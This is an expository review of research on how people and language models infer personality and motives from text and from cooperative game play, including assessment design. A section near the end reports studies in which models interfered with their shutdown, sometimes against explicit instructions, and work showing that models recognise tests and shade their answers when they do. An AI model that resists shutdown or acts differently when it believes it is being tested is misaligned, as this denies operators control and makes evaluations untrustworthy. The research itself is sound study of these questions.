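Glenn Reeder and colleagues argued in 2004 that observers use the situation to work out a person's motive, and then judge the person by that motive. They described to participants someone who helped freely, because a job required it, or in order to gain something. Participants rated the person who stood to gain as less helpful than the one whose job required it. Obeying an employer is compatible with being a helpful person, but helping for personal gain looks selfish. If observers had simply given less credit for help that the situation could explain, they would have rated these two people similarly, because a job requirement and a chance of gain can both explain the help.

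Suspicion can also remove correspondence bias. Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller reported in 1990 that readers inferred a writer's opinion from an essay even when the side was assigned, as in the Castro experiment. They did not make this inference when the writer had chosen the side but had a reason to please a professor who held the same view.

In a repeated game, every cooperative move may also protect the player's later points, so each one gives an assessor a reason to suspect a selfish motive. An assessor that treats this possible gain as proof of selfishness will underrate agreeableness. This mistake would explain the low scores in the multi-partner study, although nobody has tested whether the models in it reasoned this way.

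### Whether language models make the same errors

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared how people and five language models judge an act with an unclear motive. In their scenario, a physician either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how much higher the ratings were, on a six-point scale, when the physician reported the fraud. The human figures come from 125 people.

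| Rating of the physician | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models agreed that reporting the fraud reflects well on the physician. But people didn't think the physician who reported it was any more eager to help others, and they suspected more hostility. Every model judged the physician who reported it to be more eager to help. In four of the five cases, hostility also affected the models' judgements of character less than people's.

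The models appear to infer a kind motive from a good act, much as Jones and Harris's students inferred an opinion from an essay. However, the physician is invented and has no true motive, so we can show that the models' answers differ from people's but not that they are wrong. All five models are also old. If newer ones share the tendency, they should overrate the agreeableness of people who cooperate, but the multi-partner study found the opposite. Perhaps models infer kindness less readily when the act also earns the person points.

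In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang and colleagues looked at 53 rounds in which players announced a move they had not made earlier in that game. The study's eight models gave an average chance of 13% that the player would do as announced when they saw only the earlier moves, and 69% after they read the conversation. The players did as they had announced 40% of the time. The announcements were informative, but the models gave them too much weight.

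The researchers also added a single sentence announcing a choice to conversations that contained none. Before this change, the models' predictions matched the player's real choice 75% of the time. Afterwards, they matched it 98% of the time if the added sentence was true and 8% if it was false. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jingnan Chen and Daniel Houser in which human observers also overestimated how often people keep their promises and couldn't reliably tell which ones they would break. The eight models had to answer without reasoning first, so they may have resembled Gilbert's busy students more than readers with time to think.

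Expectations about social groups may also cause errors. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) examines whether models explain people's outcomes by internal causes, such as ability, or external ones, such as luck, in ways that depend on a person's identity. In Peters and Matz's Facebook data, women rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did, by about 0.15 standard deviations if we convert the reported test statistics, but the gap in GPT-4's scores was about 0.9. Women also rated themselves about 0.4 standard deviations higher on neuroticism, but GPT-4's scores showed no significant difference. The model may have recognised the writer's gender and applied a stereotype, or overinterpreted a warmer style of writing.

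### Which traits models score too high or too low

If models had a fixed bias in judging personality, they would make the same errors on any material. Two more studies help test this. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 scored four short letters by each of 155 Czech speakers. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reports further results from the interviews about stress.

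| Source of the scores | Material | Models | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Neuroticism | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Marengo and colleagues | Italian Facebook posts | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o | Extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Piastra and Catellani | Student essays | GPT-4o | Neuroticism, openness | – |
| Piastra and Catellani | Tweets | GPT-4o | Extraversion, openness | – |
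| Derner and colleagues | Czech letters | GPT-3.5 | "Positivity bias" on all five traits | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews about stress | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek | Conscientiousness, agreeableness | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma with conversation | Six newer models | Conscientiousness | Openness, agreeableness, neuroticism |

Six models from different companies showed the same bias, which Zhang and colleagues cite as support for their view that training for socially approved answers may cause it. But all six assessed the same 42 players under the same instructions, so the pattern could also come from the game or the scale.

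If this training were the main cause, models would rate people too favourably in every study. The results for the letters and interviews fit that prediction, but those for Facebook contradict it. Derner and colleagues tested the 1 March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on the Czech letters, and Peters and Matz tested the same version on Facebook posts. It leaned towards positive scores on the letters, but it rated the Facebook users as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than they rated themselves. The model's training was identical in both studies, so something else must have changed the direction of the errors.

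The writing situation is a plausible cause of the errors. Derner's participants were asked to write a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. Almost anyone tries to sound hard-working in a job application and caring in an apology, and a model that treats this as evidence of the writer's character makes the same mistake as the students who read the Castro essays. On Facebook, people may joke about putting off work or complain about a bad day. For the student essays, people were asked to write down whatever was on their minds, which could easily bring out worries. Marengo and colleagues also mention habits of expression on Facebook as a possible cause.

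None of these studies tested that explanation, and they differed in other ways too. Marengo and colleagues note that the verbal labels on the models' scale did not match those on the questionnaire. The direction of an error also depends on how people rate themselves. By their own answers, only about 100 of the 518 interviewees were high in agreeableness or conscientiousness, while the models put nearly 400 in the high group. Players in the multi-partner study rated themselves as quite agreeable. A model that gave everybody the same moderately high score could therefore overrate the interviewees and underrate the players.

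Training may still contribute. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing each model with its version from before this training. If both versions rated the same material on the same scale, any difference in their average scores would show how much the training adds.

### Why repeatable scores can be wrong

Researchers often check a scorer by running it again on the same text. Zhu and colleagues did this three times and calculated the reliability of the scores. It was 1.00 for conscientiousness, 0.97 for extraversion, 0.95 for neuroticism, 0.88 for openness and 0.81 for agreeableness. Yet the best correlation with the questionnaire was only 0.25, for conscientiousness. (The paper names GPT-4o mini for the repeated runs and GPT-4.1 mini for the main test, so the two sets of figures may come from different models.)

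A simple model of a score explains how this can happen. Let $\theta_i$ be person $i$'s trait level and $\hat{y}_{it}$ the score on run $t$:

$$\hat{y}_{it} = b\,\theta_i + c_i + e_{it}$$

The term $e_{it}$ is noise that changes between runs. The term $c_i$ is an error that the scorer makes about this person every time, for instance because it always takes a busy week as a sign of extraversion. If the three parts are unrelated, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then

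$$\text{repeat reliability} = \frac{b^2\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_c^2}{b^2\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad\qquad r^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma_\theta^2}{b^2\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between score and trait. Consistent errors raise the reliability but not the correlation. With a reliability of 1.00 and a correlation of 0.25, only about 6% of the variation in scores is shared with the questionnaire. The other 94% comes back on every run. The short questionnaire deserves some of the blame, but even if half the variation in its scores were noise, the share would rise only to about an eighth.

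Averaging many runs removes only $e_{it}$. With a reliability of 0.81, an unlimited number of runs would raise a correlation from 0.20 to 0.22. Consistency across runs also doesn't indicate which traits a model scores most accurately. When Peters and Matz had GPT-4 score the same posts three times, its ratings were most consistent for agreeableness (0.94) and least consistent for openness (0.73), but openness had the highest correlation with the users' own answers.

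### When models agree with each other

Agreement between different models seems like stronger evidence, because the models don't share random noise. Marengo and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on the same Facebook users. The first two columns below show each model's reliability on a single run using the most recent year of posts.

| Trait | Gemini 1.5 Pro with itself | GPT-4o with itself | The two models with each other | Both models combined with self-report |
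|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Marengo and colleagues conclude that the two models pick up similar signals relevant to personality. The figures for agreeableness suggest that most of what the models share is not the trait as the questionnaire measures it. If two sets of scores have nothing in common except the trait, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with the trait. After correction for errors in the questionnaire, Gemini's scores for agreeableness correlated with the self-reports at 0.24 and GPT-4o's at 0.21, which gives

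$$0.24 \times 0.21 \approx 0.05$$

The actual correlation between the models was 0.76. They may misread the same cues, since they learned from similar text. They may also detect something real that a questionnaire misses, such as the impression a person makes on others. If so, their scores should match friends' ratings better than self-ratings. But in the study by Peters and Matz, GPT-4's scores correlated with friends' ratings at 0.28 on average and with self-ratings at 0.31, although the sample with friends' ratings was small. A second model that agrees with the first therefore adds much less evidence than a second, independent source would.

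### Reasoning, confidence and users' approval

Gilbert's students made fewer errors when they had enough attention free to correct their first impression, so asking a model to reason before it scores might help. Zhu and colleagues told their models to find relevant cues in the interview and consider what they implied before giving a score. This made the spread of Llama's scores slightly more realistic, but it did not improve the correlations or reduce the errors for any of the three models. Reasoning can't supply evidence that the interview lacks, and a model can write a plausible reason for a wrong score. Wu and Dreher cite research showing that a model's stated reasons need not reflect the information that shaped its answer. More capable reasoning models may still do better, especially at noticing a second possible motive.

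An assessor could set aside a model's weak judgements if the model recognised them, but GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy in two tests by Piastra and Catellani. They asked it to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with every trait score. In the essays, it was more confident when it scored a trait as high, but its most confident scores were, if anything, less accurate. In the second test, they gave it fewer and fewer of a person's tweets. The correlation between its scores and self-reports fell towards zero for every trait, but its confidence fell only a little. An assessor who kept only the confident scores would therefore have kept many that were based on very little text.

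A person's approval of their own assessment is also weak evidence that it is accurate. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then complete a 50-item questionnaire. Participants rated the accuracy of both sets of results at about 4 out of 5. But people easily accept descriptions of themselves. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, which he claimed was individual to each of them, and they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

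### Scores that mix up different traits

Matšenas and colleagues found that the conversation scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at between 0.38 (agreeableness) and 0.58 (extraversion), which is better than most results from existing text. But the conscientiousness scores from the conversations resembled the extraversion scores more than the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores. The study had only 33 people, so this could be chance. The two sets of conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.42, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.67.

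In 2023 a much larger study by Jinyan Fan and colleagues found a similar weakness in a chatbot that scored personality with trained statistical models. In the study, 1,444 American students talked with the chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes. In the test sample, its scores correlated with questionnaire scores for the same trait at 0.48 on average, which is good agreement. But its scores for different traits correlated with one another at 0.35 on average. Some overlap is normal, since it occurs in questionnaire scores too, but this much suggests that the chatbot was partly measuring one general impression.

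Such a scorer could mislead a researcher who studies cooperation. Suppose it gives talkative players higher scores for agreeableness, and talkative players cooperate more because they reach agreements with their partners. The agreeableness scores would then predict cooperation even if kindness had no effect on it. To detect this, the researcher would have to check whether the scores still predict cooperation among players who are equally talkative.

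## When the player being assessed is a language model

In the multi-partner study, GPT-4o played both the agreeable partner and the neurotic partner, with a different prompt for each. The neurotic partner cooperated less, so the agreeable partner's moves alone are weak evidence that GPT-4o is kind.

People play roles too, but we assume a person's personality outlasts each role. It is less clear what a lasting trait of a language model would be. Developers first train a model to continue all kinds of text, then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), to the extent that a model has a "self", that self is the assistant character that this second stage mainly shapes. A researcher who gives a model a questionnaire may be measuring that character, another character that the prompt asks for, or just a habit of answering questionnaires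 in a certain way.

A high agreeableness score or a cooperative move therefore has at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | How it produces the result | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable tendency | The model acts considerately in most situations | Very little, unless developers retrain the model |
| Assigned role | The prompt describes a character and the model plays it | A different character |
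| Instruction | The prompt asks for cooperation | Removing the request |
| Learned test answers | The training text included the test and the approved answers | An unfamiliar test |
| Calculation | Cooperating earns more points | Payoffs that reward defecting |

### What models report about themselves

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory 20 times to each of three OpenAI models, all since superseded. The last column shows averages from an earlier survey of people.

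| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The models described themselves as more open, conscientious and agreeable than the average person, and much calmer. Their scores varied less between runs (standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.39) than scores vary between people (0.66 to 0.90), and Sakai and colleagues conclude from this that the scores are stable. A better comparison is with how much one person's answers vary between two occasions. From Soto and John's figures for agreeableness, a student's score would typically vary by about 0.30 between tests eight weeks apart ($0.62 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.76}$). GPT-4o's scores varied by 0.32, so on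 this comparison it is about as consistent as a person, although its runs were not eight weeks apart.

A model's self-reported scores may also be flattering. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After training, self-reported scores were higher for openness and agreeableness and lower for neuroticism. The training could have changed how the models behave, or only how they describe themselves.

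Models also change their answers when they can infer that they are taking a personality test. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues, who found that the answers of several model families then moved towards the socially approved end of each trait. For GPT-4 the change was about 1.2 human standard deviations, larger than most of the gaps between the models and people in the table above.

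The stated purpose of a test can also affect the scores. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, measured three antisocial traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) in seven models. In one condition the prompt presented the questions as part of a job application, and in another as part of a court's psychological evaluation. Most models lowered their scores when a good impression would help and raised them when a bad one would. The job setting generally had a larger effect than the court setting. Any lasting tendencies stayed the same between prompts, so at least part of each score reflected the situation.

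### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

Flattering questionnaire answers could still be useful if models with higher scores behaved differently. Han and colleagues tested this with 12 models and tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma and a user then disagreed, which tested whether the model would change its answer to please the user.

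About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. If the scores were pure noise, only about 5% of the links would be significant, so the questionnaires apparently contain some information about behaviour. But a researcher can't interpret that information by assuming that an agreeable model acts like an agreeable person. Only one of the 12 models, Qwen3-235B, was clearly above chance, matching the human directions 82% of the time. None of the 12 was a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to current systems.

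Asking a model about specific behaviour instead of general traits works little better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, and correlated the predictions with what each model did. For example, a model estimated how often user pressure would make it abandon a correct answer in each of many school and university subjects. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

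| What the model knew when predicting | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models did no better when the question was about themselves. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own peculiarities. The one consistent effect of naming the model itself was that its estimates for harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than its estimates for AI agents in general.

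### Setting a trait and watching the game

Researchers can't temporarily make a person disagreeable, but they can do something similar to a model with one line of text. Sakai and colleagues had their three models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against simple programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and two cooperated until the other player defected. Defecting alone earned 5 points, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and cooperating alone 0. Each model played 100 games against each program, and each game began in a new session with no memory of earlier ones.

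The models first played without any personality information. GPT-5 often cooperated with cooperative programs until the tenth round and then defected. It had been told that this round was the last, so its behaviour fits strategic cooperation. It also fits a learned answer, because textbooks describe this game at length as the standard example of cooperation breaking down at the end. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also reports that models move towards defection near the end of a game. In that study, the language of the prompt sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model.

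The researchers then told each model its own questionnaire scores. All three models cooperated more, which suggests that the scores hadn't described a tendency already guiding their play. GPT-5 now cooperated with the cooperative programs in nearly 100% of rounds, so it must have almost stopped defecting at the end. An assessor who saw only these games might take cooperation in a known final round as a sign of kindness, but the same model usually defected there when it wasn't given the scores. Calculation probably doesn't explain cooperation in the final round, but either a kind tendency or a prompt describing one could.

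Finally, the researchers set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When they set it to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with the program that always cooperated.

This effect is much stronger than any known in people. A score of 1 is about 3.7 standard deviations below the human average in the table above. Thielmann and colleagues found a correlation of only .05 between agreeableness and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If that relationship stays linear, a score this low should reduce the cooperation rate by at most about 9 percentage points. The models seem to have acted out what the word "agreeableness" suggests rather than how agreeable and disagreeable people typically play.

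Sakai and colleagues reply that the models weren't simply following the prompt, because they adjusted their moves to their opponents. This is a good argument against blind obedience. GPT-5, for example, rarely cooperated with the program that always defected, even when the prompt described GPT-5 as agreeable. But an actor playing a kind character would also respond to how others behave, so adjusting to an opponent doesn't show that the trait is the model's own. And with agreeableness set to 1, neither newer model adjusted at all.

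Other experiments found that assigned traits had effects unlike those in people. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, simulated a dispute between a buyer and a seller that people had also role-played. Models with more agreeable profiles got worse results for themselves, while none of the Big Five traits predicted how well people did. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also made the agreeable models care more about receiving or giving an apology, which counted towards the result. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that an agreeable persona greatly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness but hardly affected whether they gave in to a user who disagreed with them. A prompt may affect behaviour mainly where the link to the trait is obvious, as between agreeableness and a move called "cooperate".

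### When the stated reason changes but the choice does not

In the ultimatum game, models' explanations changed with their assigned personality even when their choices didn't. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, gave 17 small open models one of five profiles, from considerate to ruthlessly selfish. Proposers could split €40 equally or keep €32 and offer €8. Equal offers fell from 91% with the least selfish profile to 17% with the most selfish. Responders accepted the €8 about 80% of the time whatever their profile, but the reasons they gave referred to fairness in different ways.

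Ferraz and colleagues interpret this as compliance in words without a change in motivation. But the models could have made similar choices even if the profiles had changed their motives. A selfish responder accepts because €8 is better than nothing, and a considerate one may accept because refusing would cost the proposer €32. To find out whether the motives changed, a researcher would need an offer that considerate and selfish responders answer differently.

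### Openness and risk

Changing one trait in a prompt can also change another tendency that affects play. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, described models to themselves as more or less open, using adjectives of varying strength. They then asked for the smallest certain sum each model would accept instead of a gamble. From the answers to 56 gambles, they estimated how the model valued money, using a standard formula in which a gain of $x$ dollars is worth

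$$v(x) = x^{\alpha}$$

If a model weights probabilities at their stated values, a 50% chance of $100 is worth the same to it as a certain $50 when $\alpha = 1$. The equivalent certain amount falls to $42 when $\alpha = 0.8$, which makes the model risk-averse, and rises to $56 when $\alpha = 1.2$.

Without a personality prompt, the larger models were close to neutral about risk. The table shows how strongly the assigned level of openness was related to $\alpha$. (The correlation here is Spearman's, which compares rank orders.)

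| Model | Correlation of openness with risk-taking for gains |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51 |

More openness went with more willingness to take risks in GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, as it does in people, but with less in the two Gemini models. Even at the highest level of openness, GPT-4o became less cautious but not risk-seeking. All these models are now old, and Hartley and colleagues verified only in GPT-4o that the prompts changed openness as intended, so some of the differences between models could come from prompts that worked poorly.

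If the pattern holds in games, a researcher who prompts a model to be more open and sees it cooperate more can't tell whether openness or a new attitude to risk was responsible. The researcher also can't assume the answer applies to another model, because the same prompt may make that model more cautious.

### Role and style

The role a model plays can hide a trait, just as an interview about stress may hide a person's openness. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations as a casual chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. The prompt could also specify high levels of one trait, and an emotional or rational style. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the apparent personality in each of 1,080 English and 1,080 Japanese conversations.

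For openness, the role accounted for 42% of the variation between conversations and the trait instruction for 25%. Another 12% arose because the instruction had different effects in different roles. Even without any trait instruction, GPT-5.2 seemed more open when chatting than in the shop. For neuroticism, by contrast, the trait instruction accounted for 93% of the variation. Style mattered most for conscientiousness and agreeableness.

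The percentages depend on which conditions the researchers chose. They compared high openness with no instruction, and adding a low-openness condition would probably have increased the trait's share. The scores also come from a model and have the weaknesses of such scorers. A second model's scores for agreeableness correlated with the first's at only 0.50. Still, someone who tested GPT-5.2 only as a salesperson would get a poor idea of how open it seems elsewhere.

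### Self-reports and observers' reports

If a model's self-reports are unreliable, an observer may judge its personality more accurately. In *Predictive Validity of LLM Personality Reports*, Huang and Hadfi assigned personalities to language models and had each one complete a 50-item questionnaire about itself. Other models talked with each player in several scenarios and completed the same questionnaire about it. The players then played five games against each other, including the prisoner's dilemma, for ten rounds each.

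Observers' ratings of agreeableness explained 8.7% of the variation in how often players cooperated (a correlation of about 0.29). Extraversion was the most useful self-reported trait, explaining 4.8% (a correlation of about 0.22). Observers' ratings also predicted forgiveness better, while self-reports better predicted how often players switched moves or copied their opponents. Self-reports were relatively more useful in the prisoner's dilemma than in games where players mainly needed to coordinate.

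These results only modestly support observers' ratings. The work has not been peer reviewed, and its measure of cooperation includes matching the other player's choice in a game where both gain by matching, which a purely selfish player would also do. Combining both sets of ratings gave the best predictions, but adding predictors always improves the fit to the data used to estimate them, and Huang and Hadfi don't report a test on new players. The players also had assigned personalities, so the study tests whether reports can recover a role from a conversation and provides little evidence about the tendencies of a model without an assigned role.

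### Cooperation with a copy

A model may cooperate more when it believes it is playing against itself. This looks like loyalty to its own kind, but the motive could also be selfish, because a copy is likely to make the same choice and a player who expects this gains by cooperating. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, presented at an event of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) tested this second explanation.

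The payoffs used by Sakai and colleagues show how the reasoning works. Let $q$ be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. A player who treats its own choice as evidence of the other's expects $3q$ points from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ from defecting. Cooperating is better when

$$3q > q + 5(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. But a player can follow it without caring about the other player.

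Loyalty and expected similarity usually occur together, because a copy is the same model and is also likely to act the same way. Za and colleagues separated them by including strangers whose choices were correlated with the model's own. Across seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, a correlated stranger received as much cooperation as a correlated copy. This is evidence against loyalty as the explanation, and it doesn't depend on the model describing its motives. It doesn't show that every model carries out the calculation above, because a learned habit of matching those who act alike would produce the same choices.

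### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Disputes about motive matter more when a model does something potentially dangerous. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown while working through a series of tasks. One explanation was self-preservation. Another was that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and had prioritised the first.

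Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the second explanation later that year. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced in this situation and found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated clearly in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, stopped interfering.

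The effect of changing the instructions is better evidence than the written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour. A model with a strong drive towards self-preservation should have kept interfering, so the result makes such a drive unlikely in those three models. It doesn't rule out a weak one that instructions can override, because a model with that tendency would also have stopped.

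In further tests reported in September 2025, Palisade Research found that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. Unclear instructions therefore can't explain every case. The results don't establish self-preservation either, because a model trained very hard to finish tasks might interfere for that reason alone. Interference also depended on whether the prompt suggested a story about self-preservation. The prompt may have activated a real tendency, or the model may have continued a kind of story common in its training text.

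Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned in 2025 against reading too much into behaviour of this kind. They compared research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee who signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have invented a word for the swan, or just named the water and then the bird. Later analysis of another chimpanzee, Nim, found that many of his signs copied what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of AI scheming also tend to rely on anecdotes, lack proper controls and describe behaviour in terms of human motives without a clear theory.

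One reply is that harmful acts matter whatever their motive. An operator who can't shut a system down has the same immediate problem whether the system acted to preserve itself, acted to finish its task or misread its instructions. Ignoring such behaviour until researchers agree on the explanation would be a mistake. Researchers can also sometimes predict behaviour without explaining it. Za and colleagues predicted about half the variation in models' choices in new games from only 5 to 10 earlier scenarios.

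This reply is convincing about how seriously to take an incident, but the motive still affects what to do next. Clearer instructions should fix behaviour caused by conflicting instructions, but they may only hide a drive to keep running, which could reappear in situations the instructions don't cover. Forecasts based on similar games may also fail in those situations. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is therefore a reason to run better experiments, not to dismiss the behaviour.

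### What is easier and harder than with people

Researchers can rerun a model from the same starting point and change a single sentence. People remember earlier versions of a game, so experimenters such as Cox often test different people in each version and learn mainly about the group. A model can play every version without remembering the others, so a researcher can measure how much each change affects that model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test would have been much harder to interpret if the subjects had been people who had already seen the first instructions.

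A large number of runs can make it seem that there is more evidence than there is. Ferraz and colleagues collected over 400,000 decisions from 17 models. These show precisely how those models respond to those prompts, but the sample is closer to 17 for a claim about language models in general. It may be smaller still, because several models came from the same families and probably behave alike in many ways. Changing one sentence in the prompt can also alter more than the researcher intended, as when a description of openness changes a model's attitude to risk.

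The greatest difficulty is that models may behave differently when tested. People do this too, but a model's training data may have included the questionnaire, the game and published discussions of both. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could often recognise tests. Given one transcript of a test and one of ordinary use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but the changes in questionnaire answers suggest that some do. Repeating exactly the same test can't reveal such a change, because a model that recognises it the first time will probably recognise it every time.

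## Designing an assessment that can tell the explanations apart

Because repeating a test is not enough, an assessor has to decide, before collecting any data, which observations would distinguish the explanations. The steps are:

1. List the explanations that could produce the behaviour.
2. Write down what each explanation predicts in each task.
3. Add tasks until every pair of explanations makes different predictions somewhere.
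4. Simulate players with known motives and check whether the scoring method recovers them.
5. Test people, and compare the results with evidence that the scoring method did not use.

### Writing down the predictions

Writing down what two explanations predict for a task can show that no amount of data from it would tell them apart. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares formulas for how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's, using data from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved after seeing the other's choice. Two of the formulas, Reciprocity and Conditional Welfare, made the same predictions in this analysis, so the paper leaves one out.

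Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, point out a similar problem in the ordinary dictator game. When a player divides a fixed sum, every point she gives away, up to an equal split, helps the recipient and narrows the gap between them. She may be generous or just dislike inequality. These motives could be separated by letting her choose between 3 points for each player and 3 for herself with 5 for the recipient. A generous player would give the recipient 5, while one who only dislikes inequality would choose 3 each. Stanley and colleagues drew the four payoffs in every choice at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 games.

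A log of moves also omits what a player would have done in situations that never arose. With a partner who never defects, someone who always cooperates looks the same as someone who would retaliate after a single defection. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), people played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and chose from ten complete strategies. The chosen strategy shows how a player would respond to a defection even if the partner never defects, but it doesn't reveal the player's motive.

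### Completing the example of three player types

In the earlier example, the final round separated agreeable players from the others but left strategic and risk-averse players equally likely. A lottery that the player takes alone can separate those two. Suppose agreeable and strategic players take the safe option half the time, and risk-averse players take it 90% of the time:

| Probability that the player | Agreeable | Strategic | Risk-averse |
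|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in an ordinary round | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cooperates in the final round | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Takes the safe option in a lottery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Every pair of types now differs in at least one task. If a player defects in the final round and then takes the safe option three times, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{risk-averse}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.9^3}{0.1 \times 0.5^3 + 0.9 \times 0.5^3 + 0.9 \times 0.9^3} \approx 0.84$$

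Other results lead to different conclusions:

| Final round | Three lotteries | Agreeable | Strategic | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Three safe choices | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Defects | Two safe, one risky | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Defects | Three risky choices | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Cooperates | Three safe choices | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

After a defection, a single risky choice is enough to change the most likely type from "risk-averse" to "strategic", so three lotteries are too few for a confident answer.

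### Simulating players before testing people

A simulation shows how often a design would give the wrong answer. The assessor generates many players of each type, assigns each player to the most probable type and counts the mistakes. This example is simple enough to calculate exactly, assuming that the three types are equally common:

| Evidence | Players assigned to the correct type |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds only | 33% |
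| Ordinary rounds and one final round | 60% |
| The same with three lotteries | 78% |
| The same with ten lotteries | 88% |
| The same with unlimited lotteries | 93% |

More lotteries can't raise accuracy above 93%, because one in ten agreeable players defects in the final round and one in ten strategic players cooperates. To do better, the assessor needs a second game with its own final round.

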